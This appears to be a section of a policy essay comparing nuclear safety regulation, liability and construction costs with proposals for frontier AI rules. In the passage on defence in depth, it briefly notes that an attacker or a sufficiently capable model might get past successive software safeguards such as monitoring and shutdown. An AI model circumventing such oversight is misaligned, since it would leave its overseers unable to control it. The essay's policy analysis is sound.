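Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants a much stricter limit. In a 2025 podcast interview summarised by Shortform (2025), he called for reducing the risk of catastrophe to less than 1 in 100 million a year. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), a press interview from the same month, he argued that if society accepts a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, it should accept only a far smaller chance of extinction.

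His limit is less extreme than it sounds. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 100 million annual chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 expected deaths a year. The meltdown figure, however, is a thousand times stricter than the American standard that Wasil and colleagues cite, which requires reactor designs to have core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Designers of some modern reactors claim much lower frequencies.

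Russell knows that no developer could show, by testing a model, that its risk is anywhere near as low as 1 in 100 million. In *When Code Isn't Law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024) argue that regulators cannot directly analyse, specify or audit systems built by deep learning, because their behaviour emerges from training rather than design. They still want an expert agency, as in nuclear power and aviation, to contain the risks of present models while researchers look for designs that they can prove safe. They expect the agency to need licensing powers, disclosures about training data, formal verification and the ability to intervene quickly.

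If a government enforced Russell's limit now, it would therefore ban frontier models until somebody invented a different kind of AI. Russell would answer that nobody would excuse a nuclear operator for not knowing how to calculate its risk. But the United States and Britain did excuse operators, licensing reactors for almost twenty years before the Reactor Safety Study appeared. Early nuclear power would have failed the test that Russell derives from it. He could reply that those governments were reckless, or that a meltdown is much less bad than extinction, but neither reply relies on nuclear history as a model.

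### Liability and insurance

Nuclear liability law is a different kind of precedent, because governments designed it partly to help the industry grow. In the 1950s, private companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them. The US Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires operators to carry insurance and caps their liability for an accident.

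Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar regime for frontier AI. Developers would be liable for events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Their liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and exclusive, so victims would claim against the developer and not its suppliers or customers. It would also be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance up to the cap.

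Crawford's readers pointed out that a company has little reason to fear damages beyond what would bankrupt it. The insurance addresses this because a company must pay the annual premium even if no accident ever happens. Trout also worries that the most successful developers will be those that most underestimate the danger, since they will have spent the least on avoiding it. Premiums would make them pay for a risk they do not believe in. He defends the liability cap on the grounds that unlimited liability would make premiums prohibitive. He thinks raising the cap much above, say, $200 billion would make companies do less rather than take more care.

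He expects insurers to act as regulators as well. Insurers cannot price rare disasters from past claims, so they would have to model the causes and inspect the companies. American nuclear insurers already send specialist engineers into plants. They also share a single liability pool, so none has to worry that a competitor will benefit from its safety research.

The pool probably could not be made large enough for AI. American nuclear operators can together draw on roughly $16 billion for one accident, most of it from charges on every reactor owner after the event rather than from insurers. In Europe, the Paris Convention, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes it, provides at least €700 million of private cover, another €500 million at the national level and €300 million from several states together. That makes €1.5 billion, whereas compensation for the Fukushima accident has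 run to tens of billions. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* also predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Investigators may never establish whether a criminal needed a chatbot's help, whereas instruments can detect a release of radiation.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that a cap on liability does not limit the damage itself. They also take another rule from nuclear law, which makes an operator liable for harm that intruders cause if its security was inadequate. Under such a rule, an AI developer would be liable if thieves stole a poorly protected model and used it in an attack.

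### Against loosening nuclear rules for AI

Khlaaf returned to nuclear safety in the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms*, which she wrote with Sofia Guerra, another safety engineer. AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028, but a large reactor supplies about one and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that governments are trying to close this gap by weakening regulation. In May 2025 the White House ordered the NRC to decide on any application for a new reactor within 18 months and to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, under which harm is proportional to radiation dose. The Department of Energy also started a programme that allows some reactors to operate without an NRC licence.

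The report defends the linear model by arguing that nobody has a better one. Studies of low doses are hard to interpret. Some suggest more harm than the model predicts, and others suggest less or none. Critics cite the studies that suggest less harm, but they lack good data from people exposed to low doses to support their alternatives. International radiation bodies have weighed both kinds of evidence and kept the linear model. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the model is unscientific. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend on reducing tiny doses, because critics doubt the model below about 100 millisieverts and ONR's existing objective for the public is 5,000 times lower.

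Guerra and Khlaaf say critics of ALARA mistake a duty to weigh costs and benefits for a duty to reach the lowest possible dose. They accept that operators may be too cautious to win approval more easily, but want regulators to fix this in practice without changing the principle. Fingleton's diagnosis is similar, though he also thinks some dose targets are far too low.

Their other objection is that society accepted the risks of nuclear power because it supplied homes with low-carbon electricity, whereas a reactor that serves only a data centre offers the public no such benefit. The physical risk to the neighbours is the same whoever buys the power, but if tolerating a risk depends on getting something in return, they are entitled to ask what they get from the reactor.

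Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* warns of a "deregulatory ratchet", the reverse of the one Crawford describes. If the government removes one layer of review and construction is still slow, the next layer gets the blame. Removing federal checks may also provoke lawsuits and local opposition, causing the delays it was meant to prevent. The recent American changes are too new to test this prediction.

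### Does regulation explain the safety record?

Guerra and Khlaaf, who both support nuclear energy, attribute its "remarkable safety record" to the practices that governments now want to relax. The AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* quotes Guerra's view that "it's safe because we make it safe".

The Three Mile Island accident gives this view some support. Minor equipment failures confused the operators, who then turned off the plant's most important safety system, and part of the core melted. The containment building kept most of the radiation in. Regulators and companies then changed how they trained operators and designed control rooms. Containment and operator training are clearly worth having in a technology that can fail like this.

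But the companies did some of this work themselves through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they set up after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect plants and spread good practice. Trout reports that commentators have found it very effective. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the NRC, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs. The threat of government action made this self-regulation credible, so it doesn't show that the industry would have behaved as well without that threat.

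Japan's nuclear regulation did not prevent the Fukushima accident. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that Japanese governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while everyone followed the formal procedures. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, the same conflict of interest that led the US Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s. For AI, this is an argument for an independent regulator more than for any particular set of rules.

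Nobody can compare these countries with one that built the same reactors without regulation, and Hatz notes that all lessons from nuclear history have this problem. The record also supports some rules much better than others. It mostly shows that serious accidents were few, which is little evidence of whether routine doses to the public need to be as low as 0.02 millisieverts a year. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that routine doses and accidents are connected, because engineers also use the linear model to estimate the harm from accidents. If they assumed low doses were harmless, an accident would look less damaging and some of the barriers against it would look less worthwhile. That is a fair reason to be cautious about changing the model, but it does not justify an expensive filter that barely changes the dose.

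### Failures that nobody listed

An incomplete list of the ways a general-purpose model might fail can still be worth making, despite the previous objection to nuclear methods that nobody can list them all. Nuclear engineers could not list everything either, and the Reactor Safety Study overlooked several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing equipment. But it had ranked the type of accident that happened at Three Mile Island among the most probable, and the NRC, which had been moving away from the study's method, returned to it after the accident.

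Engineers also protect reactors against causes of accidents they have not thought of. Under "defence in depth", a plant has several barriers, so that if one fails for an unexpected reason, another may hold. An AI developer could similarly restrict what a model can access, monitor what it does and keep a reliable way to shut it down. But these safeguards are hard to make independent. A concrete containment building is designed to hold in radioactive material whatever caused the core to melt, whereas an attacker who gets past one software safeguard may use the same trick on the next, and so might a sufficiently capable model.

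A little evidence suggests that older safety methods work on AI. Kierans and colleagues describe research that applied two techniques from aviation and medical devices to machine learning. Researchers used one to identify how each part could fail and the other to identify unsafe interactions in the whole system, including its human operators. They found real hazards with both, but developers still needed to monitor the systems after release.

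Khlaaf's claim that companies could adopt nuclear methods any day is hard to reconcile with Judge and colleagues' claim that regulators cannot audit these systems. They may be thinking of different uses of AI. When a hospital or power grid uses AI for a defined task, engineers can list many of the dangerous outcomes and put limits around the model. But inspectors could approve every chip and line of code in a general-purpose model and still be unable to predict how it will respond to someone planning a poisoning. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn fear that nuclear comparisons distract governments from practical rules for particular sectors. They are criticising proposals for international control, but reactor methods also seem most likely to work as part of sector rules.

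### What supporters say about cost

Most supporters of the nuclear model say little about what it would cost. Trout is the main exception, since he designed his liability cap to keep premiums affordable. Fortune (2023) reported Russell's complaint that governments had been "lulled into inactivity" by decades of hearing that regulation stifles innovation. He may be right about the lobbying, but regulation could stifle innovation even if the industry says so for selfish reasons.

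Kierans and colleagues go further and argue that better documentation would make AI development both safer and cheaper. Their evidence includes interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance records could reduce a nuclear operator's liability and help it get insurance and finance. These savings are real, but the interviews do not show that they exceed the cost of producing the records. British operators already have extensive documentation, which ministers consider excessive.

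Guerra and Khlaaf answer the cost argument by saying that critics wrongly attribute all of nuclear power's costs and delays to ALARA, but neither Crawford nor Fingleton makes that claim. Answering them would require an estimate of how much ALARA adds to costs and delays, which their report does not attempt. Just Security's article concedes more than the report does, accepting that some reform is necessary, especially to speed up environmental reviews.

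The Breakthrough Institute's *Will Risk Aversion At The NRC Avert The Energy Transition?* criticises the NRC for trying to eliminate even remote risks while ignoring the benefits of new reactors. The same objection applies to affirmative safety. Under Wasil and colleagues' scheme, a model that speeds up cancer research would face the same 1 in 100,000 limit as one that writes advertisements. A regulator could consider benefits when setting the limit, but it would be setting one limit for every model before knowing what most of them could do.

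## The case for proportionate AI rules designed in advance

Some people who accept that regulation seriously harmed nuclear power still want governments to regulate AI. They think the lesson is to prepare sensible rules before anyone has a reason to panic. Winter and Bullock, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, argue for this in detail in their April 2026 essay.

Winter and Bullock concede much of what Andreessen and Thierer say about reactors. They write that over-regulation arguably had disastrous economic and environmental consequences, and that air pollution has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths that cheap nuclear power could have prevented. But nuclear physics also produced the bomb, and nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy one. Winter and Bullock expect that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural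 or industrial revolution, could matter as much to the military. They suspect that people who want no AI rules tacitly assume AI will never become that powerful.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants no rules, but it leaves open how strict the rules for ordinary uses should be. A government can treat uranium for power and uranium for bombs separately, since most power stations run on fuel enriched to about 5 per cent or less, while a bomb usually needs around 90 per cent. But a single AI model might help both a chemist and a poisoner. Rules designed to stop the poisoner could burden the chemist, which is roughly what Andreessen and Thierer fear.

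Winter and Bullock also worry about regulating too early. Detailed rules on nuclear weapons would have been foolish before anyone was developing them, and transformative AI is still only a possibility. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which the US Congress tried to anticipate the future of home taping. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. But a government needs years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers. Winter and Bullock would therefore have governments start building this capacity now and impose heavy rules only when somebody can show that they are needed.

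### What they would build first

Their first priority is information. They distinguish transparency requirements, under which companies publish facts about their models, from reporting requirements, under which companies send more sensitive facts to a government office. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The emails would have covered safety tests and the protection of model weights, the files needed to copy a model. None of those companies objected to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

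Winter and Bullock would add better protection for whistleblowers immediately and independent audits later. California's 2025 law specifically protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only those whose job is to deal with such risks. A bill in Congress would protect anyone who warns an agency about a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. They give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They think a company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning.

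Governments also need staff who understand the technology. Britain gives AISI about ten times as much money as the United States gives its counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Winter and Bullock think even the British figure is far too low. They suggest higher pay, faster hiring and a reserve corps of private experts the US government could call on in an emergency.

Winter and Bullock are willing to spend almost any amount of public money on this. They argue that a 5 per cent chance of helping with such an important transition would justify a measure even if it had a 95 per cent chance of being wasted. This is hard to reconcile with their doubts about a similar argument for precaution, in which a small chance of an infinite loss outweighs any ordinary benefit. Stakes this large can justify nearly any programme, so they don't help a minister choose between programmes.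 But most of Winter and Bullock's proposals would cost little by government standards and don't need such an extreme defence.

Winter and Bullock say the burden on companies would be negligible too. That is plausible for five companies sending a few emails, but according to Crawford's history, environmental impact statements also started small, at fewer than ten typed pages. Winter and Bullock accept that onerous reporting could harm innovation, and they rely on careful drafting and oversight by elected politicians to prevent it.

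### Rules before an accident

Their essay gives another argument for acting early, one that might persuade even people who dislike regulation. A government with no expertise when a danger becomes obvious may respond with rules that are too harsh, or that hurt the industry without protecting the public. A better-informed government could respond to the same emergency with less harsh rules. Anthropic made a similar argument in October 2024, when it called for narrowly targeted rules within eighteen months and warned that delay could lead to badly designed, knee-jerk ones. An AI company has an interest in avoiding harsh rules, but that interest is also why the argument might appeal to the industry.

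The argument depends on two claims. The first is that accidents provoke harsh rules, and the American reaction to thalidomide and the German reaction to Fukushima both support it. The second, which is much harder to show, is that a government with modest rules already in place would react less harshly.

The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 is some evidence against the idea that regulating early protects an industry from a severe reaction to an accident. The United States had licensed civilian reactors for more than twenty years and had a specialised regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the accident, the commission issued no new operating licences for almost a year, and then gave the industry a long list of new requirements.

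Supporters of early rules can reply that American nuclear rules were no longer modest by 1979, when the Three Mile Island accident happened. The Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, concluded that the rules had become so numerous and complex that they could themselves harm safety. It also criticised the NRC for focusing on licensing plants rather than on how they ran. The NRC had also neglected the Reactor Safety Study, which had pointed to this type of accident. A regulator that made better use of what it knew might have prevented the accident, so Three Mile Island supports Winter and Bullock's emphasis on expertise more than it supports early rules in general.

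Even an expert regulator may not restrain politicians. Germany's nuclear regulators had decades of experience in 2011, yet an accident in Japan led the government to close the country's plants. The British government, by contrast, approved the Sizewell B reactor less than a year after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Layfield's long public inquiry into the reactor had heard its evidence before the disaster, and it may have helped, because ministers could point to a thorough examination of the risks. But Margaret Thatcher's government strongly favoured nuclear power and might have approved the reactor without the inquiry.

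Early rules would help most if they prevented the first serious accident. Publishing and reporting requirements can do that only if somebody reads the documents, notices a problem and can make the company fix it.

### Remedies from the British review

Fingleton's review is useful to anyone designing AI rules because he tried to make an existing safety regime more proportionate without abandoning it. The UK government accepted his recommendations on safety cases and ALARP (numbers 5 to 8) in principle, but allowed more time for most of them.

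| Recommendation | Fingleton's deadline | Government plan, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Shorten safety cases | March 2026 | Agree a new approach by the end of summer 2026 and have it in use by summer 2027 |
| 6. Government defines tolerable risk | June 2026 | Expert panel reports by June 2026 |
| 7. Regulators revise their targets and guidance | June 2026 | ONR publishes new guidance in December 2026 |
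| 8. Put a test of proportionality into law | June 2026 | Consult in summer 2026 and finalise any changes by the end of the year |

#### Safety cases for the people who run the plant

Fingleton wants safety cases to be short enough for operators to use. He wants the staff closest to a hazard to lead the removal of redundant checks, and inspectors to question unnecessary complexity as well as missing evidence. The government agreed that safety cases should be concise, practical documents that operators understand and own, rather than ones consultants write to satisfy a regulator.

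An AI equivalent would tell the people running a model what its safety depends on. It might list the tools the model may use, the monitoring that must be working and the people who can shut it down. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers already write parts of such a document in a framework for managing risk and a report on how each model complies with it. But they write these partly for a regulator, and nuclear safety cases became too long when operators did the same. A hospital that uses somebody else's model would also need its own document, because the developer does not control how doctors use the model's answers.

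#### Who decides what is tolerable

Fingleton thinks ministers should define tolerable risk, because doing so means weighing a technology's dangers against its benefits to society. By his figures, one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. Inspectors cannot count this benefit when they assess a particular safety measure, but ministers could when they decide how much risk the public should accept. He says regulators have had to make such judgments because governments did not.

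One example is ONR's limit on how many people may live near a new reactor, which the law firm Stephenson Harwood describes in *Too Close To Home* (2026). ONR adds up the population out to 30 kilometres, giving more weight to people who live closer. In unweighted terms, a site fails if any 30-degree slice of the surrounding area has more than 5,000 people per square kilometre, or if the whole area has more than 1,000. The firm calls deciding what counts as an acceptable risk an "inherently political and philosophical art", and adds that governments make such decisions every day in medicine, transport and housing.

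The government took responsibility for the definition, but gave its expert panel a fairly narrow task. The panel could examine how the nuclear sector applies HSE's framework and compare it with practice abroad, in other dangerous industries and in medicine. It could not change HSE's numerical boundaries, and the government also ruled out revising the legal dose limits or the linear no-threshold model.

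No government has done the same for frontier AI, and the EU's Code leaves the criteria to developers. A minister could appoint a panel quickly, but the panel would find the benefits harder to weigh. Fingleton can multiply a reactor's output by the emissions from gas, but nobody can yet do a similar calculation for the medical discoveries a general-purpose model might make possible.

#### A presumption for low risks

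Because the ALARP duty applies even to tiny risks, Fingleton considered a "safe harbour", a fixed level at which a risk would automatically count as ALARP. He preferred a presumption that risks at or below the broadly acceptable level are ALARP unless there are strong and compelling reasons to decide otherwise. The government would create this presumption by a formal direction to ONR.

Suppose the risk to each neighbour of the invented plant, which has 1,000 neighbours and a 40-year life, is already 1 in a million a year. The plant would then cause 0.04 expected deaths over its life. Halving the risk would avert 0.02 deaths, worth £40,000 at £2 million each. At a disproportion factor of 1, the operator must make any such improvement that costs up to £40,000. Under the presumption, the operator could usually stop making improvements. The neighbours would lose a little safety, but arguing about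 whether a £30,000 valve is worthwhile could easily cost more than the valve.

In March the government asked the panel to consider whether a presumption would be appropriate, without adopting one itself. It said it would take further action if the panel's work did not achieve what Fingleton intended. ONR's proposed regulatory focus levels would have a similar effect on its inspectors, although operators would keep their legal duty. For faults that a plant is designed to withstand, ONR would raise the level for people off the site from 0.01 to 0.1 millisieverts.

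The same presumption would be dangerous for AI if it covered only the risk to each person. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, and each has a 1 in a million chance of dying because of it each year. Each user's risk is broadly acceptable by HSE's standard, but the chatbot would be expected to cause 500 deaths a year. Valuing each prevented death at £2 million, preventing them all would be worth £1 billion a year. An AI regulator would therefore also need a limit on total harm.

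The EU already has a rough AI version, a computing-power threshold that leaves most smaller models outside its strictest rules. Winter and Bullock expect such thresholds to become obsolete quickly. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. The bill would not have covered it, and changing the figure would have required a new law. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and update the definition. A presumption based on tests of dangerous capabilities might last longer than one based on cost, but it would share the tests' weaknesses.

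#### Proportion instead of gross disproportion

Fingleton found the case law on what is "reasonably practicable" inconsistent. The test in an early judgment he quotes was only whether the time, trouble and expense of a precaution were disproportionate to the risk. Other judgments required them to be grossly disproportionate, and ONR follows those judgments.

Lord Mance criticised that test in a 2011 Supreme Court case about knitting workers whose hearing had suffered from factory noise. He thought the statute required an employer only to show that it had done everything reasonably practicable. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) attributes the criticism to the court rather than to him alone. His criticism may not be binding, because the case concerned the Factories Act 1961 and not the 1974 Act.

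Fingleton wants legislation to settle the question by abandoning gross disproportion, which he says is not used internationally. Operators and regulators would decide whether a measure is proportionate by considering six factors:

- the nature of the hazard
- how likely it is to occur
- how much harm it could do, and to how many people
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- relevant guidance from ministers or the regulator
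- whether the measure might prevent or limit a desirable activity

This would probably reduce operators' costs, but it would not make inspectors' decisions easier to predict. Fingleton's list has no multiplier and doesn't weight the factors, so two reasonable inspectors could still disagree about the £2 million safety system in the earlier example.

The government's response was ambiguous. In the main text, the government promised to define gross disproportion, which suggests keeping the old test, but in the annex it promised to clarify the legal definition of proportionality with regard to Fingleton's suggestions, which could mean replacing the test. It also said that any change must maintain the present level of protection. If the government takes that literally, it cannot relax the test much.

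For AI, the sixth factor is the most useful. Suppose a safeguard stops a model from answering many chemistry questions. A regulator would have to consider the students and researchers who lose a useful tool, as well as the poisoner it might stop. This partly answers the objection that affirmative safety would treat a model for cancer research no differently from one that writes advertisements. The second factor is the hardest to apply, because nobody can reliably estimate how likely a catastrophe is. A test of this kind would also need a legal duty to reduce risk, whereas the main American state laws on frontier AI are mostly about transparency.

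### Progress by late 2026

Britain has changed its guidance and working arrangements faster than its law. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* gives operators ways to ask for clarification or a second opinion, or to raise concerns. (BAT, or best available techniques, is a test in environmental regulation similar to ALARP.) This could help companies that are afraid to challenge an inspector. The Chancellor also wrote to the industry and its regulators and, according to a witness whose evidence UK Parliament published, asked how they would increase their appetite for risk "within the law".

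ONR became the interim lead regulator for nuclear fission, and Innovation News Network reports that it held the first meeting of a group of regulators in early 2026. In September, ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers what they had changed or planned to change, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). In October, ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, wrote that it had "begun implementing" the Taskforce's recommendations (nuclear-news, *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership*, 2026).

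The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, gave a less flattering count in September, saying that only 10 of the 47 recommendations were complete. This figure comes from a second-hand report, UA.News' *Велика Британія планує оновити ядерні правила до 2027 року*. The government had promised to finish by the end of 2027 if Parliament allowed, though it did not expect one of the main reforms, a commission to settle disputes between regulators, to be fully working until summer 2028.

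The nuclear reforms are too recent to have made any plant cheaper, so an AI regulator that copied them now would be adopting untested remedies, even if the diagnosis behind them is plausible. But their slow progress is a reason to design AI rules carefully at the start, since even a government that accepts every criticism of its nuclear rules needs years to change them.

### Capacity without powers

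A government could follow most of Winter and Bullock's advice and still be unable to stop a dangerous release. Its experts might test a model and find that it could help someone attack hospitals. They could warn the company, but the company could release the model anyway. Winter and Bullock see the same weakness in self-regulation. A group of AI companies could agree on excellent safety standards, but it would have no legal authority over a company that ignored them.

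They deliberately left expanded emergency powers off their list. In their view, the US Department of War appeared to misuse powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies when it punished Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. But they admit that a government might need to take the same actions quickly in a real emergency.

Waiting for Congress to grant powers later is risky. Winter and Bullock point out, in a different argument, that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. It can act quickly after a shock, as it did when it passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks, but early preparation is supposed to avoid such hurried legislation.

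Supporters' best answer is the "if-then" rule, which a legislature passes in advance but which takes effect only if a specified event occurs. For example, a developer might have to delay release if an independent test showed that its model could guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon. Regulators would have the power to act before an emergency, and companies would know what triggered it. Someone would still have to choose the trigger, but a legislature could base it on a capability without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

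Critics of regulation worry, conversely, that an agency with staff and powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock call this a legitimate concern and would again rely on elected politicians to restrain the agency. Crawford's history of drug regulation gives reason to doubt that they would, since Congress tightened the law after each scandal.

### Whose idea of tolerable risk

If ministers decide how much risk is tolerable, the industry may persuade them to allow more. Burges Salmon, the law firm that published Nail's article, had sent the Taskforce its own test of proportionality, and Nail writes that the test in recommendation 8 is "substantively identical". The Construction Index's *Nuclear taskforce calls for regulatory reform* quotes Tom Greatrex, head of the Nuclear Industry Association, urging the government to adopt the recommendations as soon as possible.

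None of this shows improper influence. The firm disclosed its role, and its test may have been the best one anybody sent. But the government was not neutral either. It wants more reactors, and Fingleton took its commitment to nuclear power as given. The government also plans to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security in its work. When Fingleton asked whether ONR should answer to the energy department instead of the Department for Work and Pensions, some people feared it would be less independent under a department that promotes nuclear power, and he made no recommendation.

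The alternative is to leave the choice to inspectors, whom voters cannot remove and who are more likely to be blamed for an accident than for an expensive filter. Ministers at least have to defend their choice in public. They could make it harder for the industry to influence them by publishing the panel's evidence and their reasons for any departure from its advice.

AI companies would have an additional advantage because they employ so many of the people who understand the technology. Winter and Bullock note that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. A government that cannot hire its own experts will have to rely on developers for much of the evidence about how dangerous their models are, even if ministers set the limit themselves.

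## How much of nuclear power's cost came from regulation

Andreessen and Crawford blame regulation for the high price of American reactors, and Winter and Bullock accept much of that history. Prices rose steeply, partly because of safety rules. Nobody has measured regulation's share of the increase for a whole plant, and the best-known estimate, about 30 per cent, comes from a study of just one building within a plant.

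### The cost record

According to the US Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986), American nuclear plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about $700 per kilowatt of capacity, while those begun eight years later cost about $3,100. Both figures are in 1982 prices and include interest. The price of a 1,000-megawatt plant therefore rose from about $700 million to about $3.1 billion.

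Most later studies use the overnight cost, which is the cost of building a plant as if it were finished in one night, without interest. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, the political scientist Roger Pielke collected overnight costs from several studies and converted them to 2010 dollars per kilowatt.

| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about $1,000 (1960s) | up to nearly $11,000 (finished after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident) |
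| Japan | $1,300–2,400 (begun by the late 1970s, after costly first imports) | $2,200–5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) |
| South Korea | $3,500 (begun in 1972) | $1,762–2,061 (begun from 2008 to 2013) |
| China | $5,180 (begun in 1987) | about $1,300 (most recent home-grown design) |

Overnight costs at least doubled in France between the 1960s and the 2000s, while American costs rose about tenfold, according to *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025). France's state utility, EDF, built most of the 34 reactors in its first standard series in 65 to 90 months each, whereas American builders routinely needed 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s. Costs rose only modestly within that French series and increased more when EDF moved to bigger and more complicated designs.

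Liu and colleagues compiled China's nuclear costs from public sources and found that they had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly level. Pielke's first and last figures imply a much larger fall, partly because China's first big plant used expensive French technology.

### Disputes over the foreign figures

The experience of South Korea and China suggests that reactors need not become more expensive. Before the Chinese data, the main evidence for this view was a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, summarised in the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. They gathered overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those ever built. Yip, Lovering and Nordhaus noted in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power* that the best-known earlier studies had covered only 157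 reactors in the United States and France. From the wider sample, they concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, rejected that conclusion. They pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures came from the national nuclear utility without an independent audit. They also thought the French figures were too low. France's state auditor had left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, and the utility had also paid about €23 billion in interest. Adding both would raise the total from €73 billion to €106 billion.

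Critics objected mainly to the use of overnight cost, which leaves out interest. Reactors take years to build, so this measure misses much of the harm that delay does. In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied that the critics had confused several different things, including rising costs and failures to predict costs. A plant can go far over budget without costing more than the plant before it.

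The critics seem right that rising costs were normal after 1970. But costs rose tenfold in the United States and only doubled in France, which built fairly similar reactors, and that gap is hard to explain by technology alone. Something about how Americans built and regulated plants must have made a large difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regulation, because the countries also differed in who owned the plants, how many designs they used and how their builders worked.

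South Korea and China also saved money by learning to make reactor parts at home after starting with imported reactors. Liu and colleagues report that some Chinese components, such as tubes and pumps, cost half as much as imported ones. The United States could not have saved money this way because American companies already made their own parts in the 1960s. Liu and colleagues also credit stable regulation, state support and good construction management, but they don't estimate how much each contributed.

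### Estimates of regulation's share

The Energy Information Administration's analysts attributed about $1,800 of the American increase of $2,400 per kilowatt to greater use of labour, materials, equipment and land. They attributed the other $600 to interest, longer construction and prices that rose faster than general inflation. Regulation could have contributed to both parts, because a rule can require more equipment and cause delay. The breakdown therefore doesn't show how much of the increase came from safety rules.

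The analysts wanted to estimate that share statistically, but they had no direct measure of how much regulation there was. Earlier researchers had used either a weighted count of rules or the total capacity of the nuclear industry. They used capacity because regulators discover more problems as more plants operate. But builders also gain experience as an industry grows, which should make plants cheaper, so capacity reflected two opposite effects on cost.

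Construction time predicted cost much better. The analysts warned that time was a stand-in for design changes, safety retrofits and poor productivity, which they could not measure separately. The one clear effect of management they found was that utilities that managed their own construction had lower costs, which fell as they gained experience.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) had more detailed accounts in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. They first calculated a learning rate for 107 American plants, meaning the percentage by which cost falls each time an industry doubles its total capacity. It was minus 115 per cent, so each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. Costs also rose within all four of the most common standard designs, which MIT News described as surprising. Thierer's quotation about regulation "clobbering" the learning curve fits this result,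 but so would anything else that made later plants harder to build.

They then divided the costs of one standard design into 61 categories. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 per cent of the increase was in indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision, administration and temporary buildings. Pielke counts regulatory reviews among these costs, but the 72 per cent is not regulation's share, because the accounts record how much a utility spent on supervisors without recording why it needed so many. The government database behind the figure attributed the increase partly to a proliferation of safety rules and the constant redesign that followed, but also to starting construction with too little engineering done and to low morale among workers.

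The 30 per cent estimate comes from another part of their research, on the containment building. They worked out how changes in wages, prices, wall thickness and the speed of work affected the building's cost between 1976 and 2017, and assigned these changes to broader causes. They attributed about 30 per cent of the cost increase to safety staff and inspectors interrupting work on site, and another 30 per cent or so to redesign. Most of the rest came from a decline in workers' performance that no rule directly caused.

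This estimate is less precise than it looks. Nobody had recorded how much work slowed because of inspections and how much because of poor management, so the researchers relied on engineering knowledge and published papers to divide the slowdown among the three causes. The building's direct costs were also only 3 to 4 per cent of a whole plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, and regulation's share could easily differ for pumps, pipes or control systems.

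The redesign of the containment building shows why even a perfect record might not settle how much of the cost came from regulation. About 80 per cent of the building's cost increase came in the period after 1987, during which Westinghouse introduced the AP1000. In an emergency, air flows between the AP1000's steel shell and its concrete wall and cools the shell without help from operators. The steel has to stand on its own, so it is five times as thick as before. Westinghouse wanted a plant that was safer, simpler and easier to build, and no rule required it to use this method. Much of the extra steel would therefore count as spending on safety, but it might not count as spending that regulators demanded.

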